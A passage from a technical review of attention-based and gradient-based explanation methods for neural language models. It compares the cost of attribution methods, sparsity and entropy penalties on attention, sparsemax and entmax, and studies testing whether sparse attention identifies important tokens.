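Integrated gradients performed best in Nguyen and colleagues' steering comparison, but they did worse on average than gradient times input in all three of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tasks and came last in HETA's whole-token deletions. A coarse calculation can't be the main reason for the worse results, because Nguyen and colleagues used only five integration steps. The purpose of the scores may matter more, since steering requires distinguishing tokens that support the preferred answer from those that oppose it, while a deletion test mostly rewards finding tokens whose removal does damage.

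### What the methods cost

The table gives the approximate number of runs through the model needed to score a 500-token prompt. Each backward pass needs a forward pass first.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or one Jacobian Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| MoreauGrad | One per optimization step | One per optimization step |
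| Occlusion | 501 | 0 |
| Noiser | 10,000 to 55,000 | 0 |
| HETA | At least 501 | Extra passes for each token's second derivatives |

Noiser's range depends on whether the ten-step search runs once per token or once for each of the ten noise vectors. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't report running times.

*HETA* reports 455 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens on GPT-J, using one A100 graphics card. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because masking every token separately would take 512,000 forward passes, or about 1,100 a second. At roughly 6 trillion operations per pass, that rate would require more than 20 times the card's peak speed, before counting the second derivatives. Either most inputs were much shorter than 512 tokens or the code uses a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe. The paper also lists the same time for inputs twice as long.

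Extra computation doesn't always improve results much. Liu and colleagues extended Fisher Scope from one direction to 256, which takes 256 backward passes, and the deletion results improved only marginally. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues replaced Noiser's search with a fixed noise level based on the size of the embeddings. The average score on the facts task fell only from 1.81 to 1.72, and the fixed level did better than the search on both Gemma models.

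## Training experiments that constrain attention

The noise-reducing methods compared so far change only how saliency scores are calculated. Other researchers train the model itself to concentrate its attention weights. They add a penalty for spread-out weights to the training loss, replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros, or make the model favour nearby tokens regardless of content.

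### Penalizing spread-out weights

Write $z_i$ for the relevance score of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its attention weight. Entropy measures how spread out the weights are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token has all the weight, and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Relevance scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 give softmax weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Their entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

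*Attention with Sparsity Regularization for Neural Machine Translation and Summarization*, a 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues, tried two penalties on such weights. One adds the entropy to the training loss, and the other rewards a large maximum weight (the L∞ norm):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_t H(p^{(t)}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\sum_t \max_i p_i^{(t)}.$$

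Here $t$ runs over the words the model generates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing the L1 norm, a common way to make weights sparse, would have no effect because softmax weights always add up to 1.

A model can reduce either penalty without finding better tokens. Doubling all three relevance scores, for example, changes the weights to 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 and lowers the entropy to 0.73, but leaves the tokens in the same order. Softmax weights also never reach exactly zero, however strong the penalty.

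Thorne and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, tested whether an entropy penalty moves attention towards the words people consider important. Their LSTM classifier predicted whether one sentence (the premise) implied another (the hypothesis), contradicted it or did neither. They also tried a pair of penalties that pull the largest attention weight in each sentence towards 1 and the smallest towards 0. They compared the words whose attention weight exceeded a threshold with the words people had highlighted. The table gives F1 scores for this comparison, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for a perfect match.

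| Source of the selected words | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no penalty | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention, entropy penalty | 16.1 | 46.0 |
| Attention, largest and smallest weights penalized | 19.1 | 51.0 |
| Attention, all penalties | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| LIME | **53.7** | **61.6** |

The entropy penalty raised the F1 score on the hypothesis but lowered it on the premise. A trivial baseline that selects every word has a precision of 18.5% on the premise and 35.2% on the hypothesis, which gives F1 scores of about 31 and 52. All four versions of attention scored below this baseline on the premise, and only the version with all the penalties scored above it on the hypothesis.

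LIME, which removes words and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, matched the human highlights best but took 64 seconds per example instead of 0.01. These comparisons with human highlights measure plausibility, since people chose the highlighted words without reference to the classifier.

*Sparsity Forcing* (Chen, He et al., 2025) applied an L∞ penalty to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images and videos, and then let it use only 25% of its tokens. The model's average score over four benchmarks fell from 73.2 to 67.6. Accuracy dropped by 7 points on questions about charts but by only 0.8 on one video benchmark.

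Chen and colleagues compared a penalized model using a quarter of the tokens with an ordinary model using all of them, so we can't attribute the drop in performance to the penalty alone. But using few tokens doesn't have to cause a large drop. The same model averaged 72.8 with 26.4% of its tokens after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and token savings together. Chen and colleagues argue that a sharpness penalty is only a proxy because it doesn't control how many tokens the model will need.

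### Replacing softmax

Sparsemax turns relevance scores into the closest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1:

$$\operatorname{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\ \|p - z\|^2.$$

This means subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing negative results with zero, so that $p_i = \max(0, z_i - \tau)$. For scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1 is 0.75. The weights are then 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0.

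A wider family of functions, α-entmax, has softmax and sparsemax as special cases:

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. The table compares them on the same three scores.

| Function | Score 1.5 | Score 1.0 | Score 0.1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
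| 1.5-entmax | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 |

The third token keeps a small weight under 1.5-entmax. Its score would have to fall to about −0.14 before the weight became zero.

Sparser weights aren't necessarily more stable. Raising the highest score by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to its softmax weight and 0.05 to its sparsemax weight. Sparsemax also has kinks, like a ReLU. The third token's weight stays at zero while its score is below 0.75, then rises by two-thirds of any further increase. With 1.5-entmax, the slope grows gradually from zero. A model that uses sparsemax can therefore have jumps in its gradient that an otherwise identical softmax model lacks, though experiments are needed to show how much this affects saliency scores.

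Most experiments with these functions have measured task performance. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) tested sparsemax and two variants, fusedmax and oscarmax, in place of softmax in translation models for ten language pairs. The two variants encourage groups of words to share the same weight. Every function scored within one point of the best on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The paper treats this as evidence that sparsity doesn't restrict accuracy, although one BLEU point can be a meaningful difference between translation systems.

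*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) extended α-entmax to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Transformers have many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. The paper's adaptive version learns a separate α for each head, which avoids forcing sparsity on heads that work better with spread-out weights. On four translation datasets, the largest with 4.5 million sentence pairs, replacing softmax never lowered the BLEU score and tended to raise it slightly.

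Some results suggest that sparsity improves accuracy. *Crisp Attention* (2025) removed 80% of the attention weights of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, while fine-tuning it on film reviews. Accuracy rose by 0.97 percentage points to 91.59%. The paper's hypothesis is that sparsity prevents overfitting by making the model rely on fewer features. However, the standard validation set for this task, SST-2, has only 872 sentences, so the improvement amounts to about eight more sentences classified correctly. With a sample that small, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.9 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

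### Favouring nearby tokens

Position can also determine which tokens receive attention. Guo, Zhang and Liu (2019), in *Gaussian Transformer*, start from the observation that nearby words usually matter more to each other than distant ones. Their example is a sentence about buying "a new book" with "a new friend" in New York, where only the first "new" describes the book. Their model multiplies each attention weight by a bell curve centred on the current token and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as subtracting a penalty from the relevance scores before softmax:

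$$p_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(z_j - w\,d_j^2\big).$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to token $j$ in words, and $w$ is a positive number the model learns. The curve is a prior, a pattern fixed in advance that doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

Suppose the token with the highest relevance score is five words away and the other two are close. With $w = 0.1$, the prior reverses its position:

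| Relevance score | Distance | Score after penalty | Softmax weight | Weight with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | −1.0 | **0.54** | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | **0.69** |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The most relevant token now has the smallest weight. It would need a relevance score of 3.4, instead of 1.5, to have the same weight as the adjacent token. With $w = 1$, its weight would be less than one ten-billionth. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large for a token ten words away as for one five words away.

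A second version uses the penalty $|w d_j^2 + b|$, where $b$ is zero or negative. A negative $b$ reduces the weight a token gives to itself. For example, with $w = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for the token itself and zero for its immediate neighbours.

Guo and colleagues tested the prior on the same kind of sentence-pair task as Thorne and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on the development sets of MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. "Matched" pairs come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds.

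| Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a prior | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Weight inversely proportional to distance | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| Linear penalty | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Extra convolution layers | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Gaussian prior | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Gaussian prior, less weight on the token itself | **80.3** | **80.5** |

Every way of favouring nearby words helped a little, so the evidence for favouring them is stronger than the evidence for using a Gaussian to do it. Each development set has just under 10,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the plain Gaussian prior and the linear penalty on matched pairs. Guo and colleagues also chose the model's depth on these development sets.

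On the final test sets, the model reached 89.2% on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and 80.0% on matched MultiNLI pairs. The best earlier single models trained without outside data scored 88.9% and 79.3%. On harder subsets, which leave out pairs that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone, it beat earlier models by about 4 to 6 points. But those earlier models had quite different designs, and the comparison didn't include the same transformer without the prior, so it doesn't show that the prior caused the larger lead.

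Information from distant words can still reach a token indirectly because the model stacks several layers. It can move from a word to its neighbour in one layer, and from that neighbour to another word in the next. Accuracy was highest with three encoding layers. This indirect flow makes Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention weights as explanations more serious, because in later layers a large weight on a neighbour may reflect information from a word much further away.

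### Sparsemax in a summarization model

*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) found that the performance loss from sparsity depended almost entirely on where in the model it was applied.

Their model summarized news articles. Its encoder, which reads the article, and its decoder, which writes the summary, each had four layers with eight attention heads per layer. The researchers trained versions with sparsemax in different places and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with human summaries.

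| Where the model used sparsemax | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 38.76 | 17.13 |
| Encoder | 38.73 | 16.68 |
| Everywhere except the decoder's top layer | 38.51 | 16.87 |
| Everywhere except the copy head | 38.30 | 16.47 |

Sparsemax set 97% of the encoder's attention weights to zero but hardly changed the scores. Retraining the ordinary model from different random weights changed ROUGE-2 by 0.36, which is about the size of most differences in the table.

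When Baan and colleagues also used sparsemax in the copy head, which is in the decoder's top layer and copies words directly from the article into the summary, the ROUGE score fell by roughly half. They suspect that sparsemax interferes with the training loss or with the handling of words outside the model's vocabulary. Sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero, which could plausibly cause both problems. If the weights serve as copying probabilities, the model can't copy a word whose weight is zero, and the logarithm in the training loss is undefined at zero. Softmax avoids this because it gives every word a probability above zero.

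Baan and colleagues also removed heads to see which ones mattered. In the ordinary model, removing any single head other than the copy head did not significantly change ROUGE-1. In the version with softmax only in the decoder's top layer, removing any one of nine heads did, which suggests that individual sparse heads matter more to performance. But when they trained the models to switch off as many heads as possible, the sparse model could do without 43 of 64 heads, compared with 34 for the ordinary one. Among the surviving encoder heads, the one with the strongest preference for particular parts of speech attended almost exclusively to "the", a word that carries little information about a news story.

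### Training attention towards human-marked words

A penalty on entropy rewards concentration on any token. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, instead trained models to attend to words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. They added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \operatorname{BCE}(m, p).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each marked token and 0 for the others, and $p$ contains the attention weights in the model's last layer. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is small when marked tokens have weights near 1 and unmarked tokens have weights near 0. Attention weights sum to 1, so several marked tokens can't all have weights near 1, and the loss is lowest when they share the weight equally. In the film-review data, people marked 46% of the tokens, so this training doesn't necessarily concentrate attention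 on a few.

Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 classification tasks, three times each with different random seeds. The tasks included detecting hate speech, recognizing arguments and finding names. The table shows the number of tasks on which the extra term raised the average F1 score. It also shows the number on which the 95% interval for the improvement, estimated from the three runs, was entirely above zero.

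| Model | Tasks with a higher average | Tasks with a consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

The average rose in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as we would expect by chance if the extra term had no effect. BERT's gains were more consistent, though Kamp and colleagues warn that three runs are too few for reliable intervals. Its largest gain was in recognizing arguments about topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Human guidance may have helped BERT there by reducing its reliance on topic-specific words, but Pythia and GPT-Neo didn't benefit on either version of the task.

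### Spreading attention out to reduce bias

Some researchers have trained attention in the opposite direction. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted to stop hate-speech classifiers from reacting to single words. A classifier trained on abusive posts may learn that "girl" or "Muslim" is itself a sign of hate, and then flag harmless sentences that contain it. Their method, EAR, rewards high entropy in every layer:

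$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell},$$

where $H^\ell$ is the average entropy of the tokens' attention weights in layer $\ell$. If "girl" attends mostly to itself, its entropy is low and its internal representation changes little from one sentence to another. Higher entropy makes the model use more of the surrounding words.

Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without EAR on two collections of misogynistic posts, one in English and one in Italian, and on a collection of English tweets with many kinds of targets. They measured bias on artificial sentences in which each identity word appeared equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. The AUC for an identity word is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful sentence containing the word as more hateful than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses.

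| Dataset | AUC, BERT | AUC, with EAR | Test F1, BERT | Test F1, with EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | **80.1** | 69.6 | **70.9** |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | **48.6** | 81.6 | **83.3** |
| Hate speech, many targets | 69.4 | **74.3** | 64.7 | **83.1** |

The English misogyny results are the most convincing, because bias fell substantially without hurting performance on ordinary posts. On the Italian artificial sentences, both classifiers did slightly worse than guessing. The 18-point jump in test F1 in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the posts in that test set are hateful and a classifier that labelled everything hateful would score about 82. The improvement in AUC doesn't have this problem, since AUC depends on how the classifier ranks sentences and not on how many it labels hateful.

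Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to look for words that an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had overfitted to. In the English misogyny data, the ten words with the lowest average entropy included "girls", "shut" and "stupid". For these classifiers, concentrated attention was a warning sign that the model was ignoring context, so low entropy isn't desirable in itself. This doesn't directly contradict the studies that reward concentration, because translation may require attention to one source word, while hate-speech detection requires the whole sentence.

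### What accuracy can and cannot show

If a constrained model performs as well as an otherwise identical unconstrained one over several training runs, the constraint does little harm on that task. Baan and colleagues' encoder, for example, didn't need the 97% of weights that sparsemax removed. A gain is harder to interpret, because sparsemax, a preference for nearby words and EAR push attention in different directions, yet each has come with slightly better scores on some task. Any of them may help simply by limiting how closely the model can fit its training data.

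Equal accuracy is especially uninformative when a task hardly depends on attention. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained recurrent classifiers that differed only in how they computed attention weights, along with a simple model that ignored word order. The table shows the models' accuracy on four text-classification datasets.

| Classifier | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
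| Softmax | 86.16 | **91.79** | 96.28 | **75.80** |
| 1.5-entmax | 86.11 | 91.72 | 96.30 | 75.72 |
| Sparsemax | **86.27** | 91.52 | **96.37** | 75.72 |
| No attention or word order | 82.54 | 88.96 | 95.62 | 68.78 |

The three attention functions never differ by more than 0.3 points in accuracy. On AgNews, a dataset of news stories labeled by topic, the model without attention is within a point of the others, so a classifier could attend to useless words there and lose almost no accuracy. Treviso and Martins therefore tested the quality of the explanations separately.

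*SPEAR* (2026) similarly argues that attention in models that predict numbers can become too sharp, too uniform or erratic between neighbouring inputs without much effect on accuracy, which makes the weights hard to interpret as measures of importance. It adds one penalty to control concentration and another to make the weights vary smoothly. Unlike an entropy penalty, the smoothness penalty directly addresses fluctuation.

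Equally sparse models can also attend to quite different parts of the input. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) compared two penalties on image models at 75% sparsity. It scored how well the attended areas matched human outlines of objects by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either one covered. The score was 0.56 with an entropy-based penalty and 0.36 with an L1 penalty. A match with human outlines is again evidence only of plausibility.

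Accuracy is more informative when an experiment tests whether concentrated attention causes good performance. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining a model on abstract data improved its later performance on the HAYSTACK task, and that three of the attention heads responsible had low entropy. The researchers then took a model without this pretraining and pushed three of its heads to the same average entropy, 0.8. Across ten random seeds, it did substantially worse than the model with the pretrained heads. They concluded that low entropy was probably a side effect of what the heads had learned, so copying the concentration of a successful model's attention doesn't reproduce its abilities.

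## Tests of whether sparse attention identifies the important tokens

A classifier with sparsemax attention may give weight to only a dozen words of a long film review. Those words are the reasons for its decision only if the vectors given weight are the ones that mattered and each vector represents the token at its position.

Bastings and Filippova's objection applies to the second assumption, because an encoder has usually mixed information between tokens before attention combines the vectors. Suppose the encoder turns "badly" in "film drags badly" into a vector made of 50% of its own embedding, 30% of that of "drags" and 20% of that of "film". If sparsemax then puts all its weight on this vector, the entropy of the attention weights is zero, but the output still depends on all three words. If the output is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, the gradient norms for "badly", "drags"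 and "film" are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, and the entropy of those shares is 94% of the maximum for three tokens.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* argued against using ordinary, non-sparse attention as an explanation, partly by showing that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. They found these weights by changing the attention in a trained classifier and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) points out that some of the new weights fell mostly on words that seemed irrelevant to the task.

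In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first, because one decision can have several valid explanations. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had imposed the alternative weights on an already trained model. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to make the same predictions with different attention, training seldom produced weights as misleading as the imposed ones.

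Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this second experiment shows much. A new model that has to copy the old one's mistakes will probably use the same patterns in the data, and so attend to similar words. And if we don't know which explanations are valid, we can't tell whether a very different set of attention weights is a good alternative or a bad one.

Their own explanation of the dispute is more useful. In these classifiers, the final logit is a weighted average of the logits that each vector would produce alone:

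$$\text{logit}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i = w\cdot h_i+b.$$

Here $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$. If every $\ell_i$ is about the same, the attention weights $\alpha_i$ hardly matter. Tutek and Šnajder found roughly this in an LSTM that separated world news from business news. A single vector alone gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. Replacing the learned attention with uniform weights lowered the F1 score by only 2.3 points with one LSTM layer, and did not lower it with three. Attention mattered more on longer texts, where uniform weights in the one-layer model lowered F1 by 10 points on IMDB film reviews and 22 on hospital discharge summaries.

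Tutek and Šnajder then penalized the squared distance between each vector and its token's embedding, so that vectors would keep more information about their own tokens. With this penalty, replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones lowered the F1 score on IMDB by 56 points, while the score with learned attention fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The model's decision now depended on the weights, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to explain it. Tutek and Šnajder also define relevant words by human judgement, so their standard of faithfulness partly measures plausibility.

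### Comparing sparse attention with gradient scores

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) extended this dispute to sparse attention. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a two-layer transformer on three two-class datasets: IMDB film reviews, the shorter review sentences of SST, and newsgroup posts from 20News. In both models, a final attention step combined the encoder's vectors using either softmax or a sparse alternative.

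To measure how many tokens influence each vector, they took the gradient of the vector's length with respect to every token's embedding. They divided the L2 norm of each gradient by the sum of all the norms and computed the entropy of the resulting shares. Dividing this entropy by its maximum possible value gives 0 if a single token influences the vector and 1 if all tokens influence it equally.

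| Classifier | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

SST sentences average about 17 tokens. At that length, a normalized entropy of 0.93 is equivalent to about 14 tokens with equal influence, and 0.63 to about six. So the attention weight on one position applies to a mix of tokens, even when the attention is sparse.

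Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may even lead the encoder to mix tokens more. These figures don't support that, since the entropy was lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, though usually by less than the standard deviation across texts.

They also measured how well attention agreed with gradient scores for both the tokens and the encoder's vectors. The table gives Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

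| Classifier and dataset | Tokens, softmax | Tokens, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

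In every row, attention agreed better with the importance of vectors than with the importance of tokens, as we would expect if the encoder had already mixed the tokens. But some of the near-perfect agreement under sparsemax is automatic. A vector with zero weight normally also has a gradient of exactly zero, so many of the same vectors tie for last in both rankings.

For tokens, though, ties limit how high the correlation can go, because sparse attention gives most tokens the same score, zero, while their gradient scores all differ. Treviso and Martins report that sparsemax selected about 13 words per IMDB review in their own classifiers. If 13 of a review's 234 tokens have nonzero weight, the version of Kendall's correlation that Meister and colleagues used can't exceed about 0.33, even when attention selects the 13 tokens with the highest gradients and ranks them in the same order. Meister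 and colleagues found that the correlation on IMDB fell as attention became sparser, and concluded that sparsity might make attention less faithful. At least part of that fall could be due to the ties.

The correlation did not always fall. On SST, the LSTM's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45. When Meister and colleagues instead measured importance by deleting tokens, sparsemax raised the correlation in three comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

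#### Whether sparsity spreads importance out

Meister and colleagues varied sparsity with a function called sparsegen, which has a setting $\lambda$ below 1. Its simplest form divides the relevance scores by $1-\lambda$ and then applies sparsemax, so a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser weights. For example, relevance scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 become weights of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14 with $\lambda=-3$, and 1, 0 and 0 with $\lambda=0.5$.

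For each model, they computed the correlation between $\lambda$ and the entropy of the tokens' gradient scores. If sparse attention concentrates importance on a few tokens, this entropy should fall as $\lambda$ rises.

| Classifier | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

All six correlations are negative, so the entropy fell as attention became sparser. But Meister and colleagues conclude the opposite, that importance spreads out over more tokens as attention becomes sparser. They kept both that sentence and the six correlations in the version published at a conference in August 2021. Either the signs or the sentence must be wrong. If the correlations are right, importance was more concentrated when attention was sparser, but they don't show by how much.

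Meister and colleagues describe the entropy as high in every model and setting, and take this to mean that no small set of important tokens emerged. But in a long text, entropy can be high even when one token matters far more than any other. Suppose a review has 234 tokens, one with a gradient norm of 10 and the rest with norms of 0.1. The normalized entropy is still 0.81, because the small shares of the other 233 tokens add up.

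Noise makes this worse because norms can't be negative, so random fluctuation gives every token some importance and raises the entropy. The gradient scores used as the benchmark also change under small disturbances and when the model is retrained, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that such scores aren't ground truth. Their experiments show that positions correspond only loosely to tokens, and that sparsemax doesn't fix this. The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation is much weaker.

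### A test with a known answer

Experiments on images can avoid the mixing problem. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built mosaics of nine small photographs. One, showing a car, a plane or a bird, determined the label, and the other eight came from other classes. A network scored each photograph separately, attention combined the photographs in proportion to these scores, and a second network classified the result. Each attention weight therefore referred to a single photograph.

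The table shows how often the photograph that determined the label received the highest score, averaged over three training runs. In the first setting, attention combined the raw photographs, and in the second it combined their vectors after six layers of processing.

| Attention | Raw photographs | After six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 80.0% | 83.6% |
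| Sparsemax | **91.4%** | 85.5% |

All six models classified 94% to 96% of the mosaics correctly. With sparsemax, the models picked the right photograph much more often in the first setting and slightly less often in the second. The entropy penalty made the weights more concentrated in both settings but did not help the models pick the right photograph. On an artificial dataset of points described by two numbers each, sparsemax made almost no difference.

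Pandey and colleagues also show that a model can classify correctly while attending to the wrong segment. In one three-class example, the network learned to give the decisive segment a high score when it belonged to class 1 or 3, but a low score when it belonged to class 2. Mosaics of class 2 therefore produced a blend of background segments, and the classifier learned to label background as class 2. It was always correct, although the decisive segment received the highest score only about two-thirds of the time. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the model had identified class 2 from a background segment, when its prediction actually depended on the absence of any segment resembling class 1 or 3.

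### Whether readers can guess the prediction

Treviso and Martins reached a more favourable view of sparse attention. Their classifiers were about equally accurate with softmax and sparse attention. They treat an explanation as a message to a "layperson", which is a simple linear model. An explanation method selects a few words from a text and passes them to the linear model without their order. The message succeeds if the linear model makes the same prediction as the classifier, whether or not that prediction is correct.

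The messages had five words on SST and ten on the other datasets. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Words chosen by | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 |
| Gradient times input | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 |
| Softmax attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | **97.59** | 81.00 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | **85.23** | 93.32 | 97.29 | 82.20 |
| Sparsemax attention | **85.23** | **93.34** | 95.92 | **82.50** |

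The methods in the first three rows explain the same classifier, so attention clearly beat gradients there. The methods in the last two rows explain different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only within one classifier. Some classifiers' predictions are easier to guess than others', so the small lead of sparse attention on three datasets is weak evidence that sparsity improved the choice of words.

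People also took the test, seeing the selected words from 200 film reviews as a word cloud. Five words chosen by softmax attention let them guess the prediction 89.25% of the time, compared with 89.00% for sparsemax and 73.50% for gradients. On pairs of sentences, the simple model did better with sparsemax's words than with softmax's (88.0% against 76.5%), but people did worse (68.25% against 72.00%).

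A message can succeed without containing the words the classifier used. Treviso and Martins also trained a separate network to choose the words, together with the layperson, and sometimes showed it the classifier's prediction. With under three words per film review, people guessed correctly 96.75% of the time. Such a network can succeed by sending any word that signals the answer, such as "awful" for a negative review. Treviso and Martins treat the success rate as a measure of plausibility.

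They argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because words with zero weight play no part in the decision. That would be true if attention combined the words' own embeddings, but their classifiers, like those of Meister and colleagues, run a recurrent network first, so a word with zero weight can still affect the output through its neighbours' vectors. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because attended words can be good clues to a prediction even when the model also relied on many others.

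### Comparing regularized attention with human annotations

Thorne and colleagues had already found mixed results for an entropy penalty in their comparison with human highlights. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, ran a broader test on sentence pairs, hateful posts and restaurant reviews. They trained LSTM classifiers with one of three penalties added to the loss: for entropy, for differing from human highlights, or for differing from simple rules that favour nouns, verbs and adjectives. They then measured how well the attention weights separated highlighted words from the rest.

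The paper describes the gain from the entropy penalty as marginal, and the gain depended on the penalty's strength. In one example, the task was to decide whether "Two children are on a rug" follows from a longer sentence about children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks. At a strength of 0.06, attention kept only "with" in the longer sentence and "rug" in the shorter one. The F-score on this task dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. The penalty made attention more selective, but a reader cannot tell from "with" why the shorter sentence follows.

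Nguyen and colleagues report that with the penalty, recall rose and specificity fell, which means that attention selected more of the highlighted words and also more of the others. Confusingly, they interpret this as the model becoming cautious and dropping words. The overall comparison doesn't depend on that interpretation.

The number of LSTM layers mattered more than any of the penalties. Agreement with human highlights fell under all three methods as the number of layers rose from one to three and five, although classification improved. The researchers suggest that deeper encoders suppress the information that distinguishes one token from another. This explanation fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that attention weights matter less to the prediction in deeper networks. Agreement with human highlights measures only plausibility, but it's hard to see how attention could identify important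 tokens reliably once the vectors at different positions become similar.

### Removing most attention connections from a language model

The experiments so far used small classifiers and examined one attention step in each. Language models have hundreds of attention heads across many layers. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made all the heads sparse in pretrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (7 billion).

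Their method adds a gate to every connection, or edge, between two tokens in an attention head. Each gate is randomly set to 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 computed from the two tokens' vectors. The model multiplies the usual softmax weight by the gate, so a gate of 0 blocks all information along that edge. For example, if the softmax weights are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13 and only the first gate is 1, the weights become 0.54, 0 and 0.

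A penalty with a fixed strength could close too many gates and damage the model. Draye and colleagues instead minimize the expected number of open gates on condition that the model still predicts text well:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau.$$

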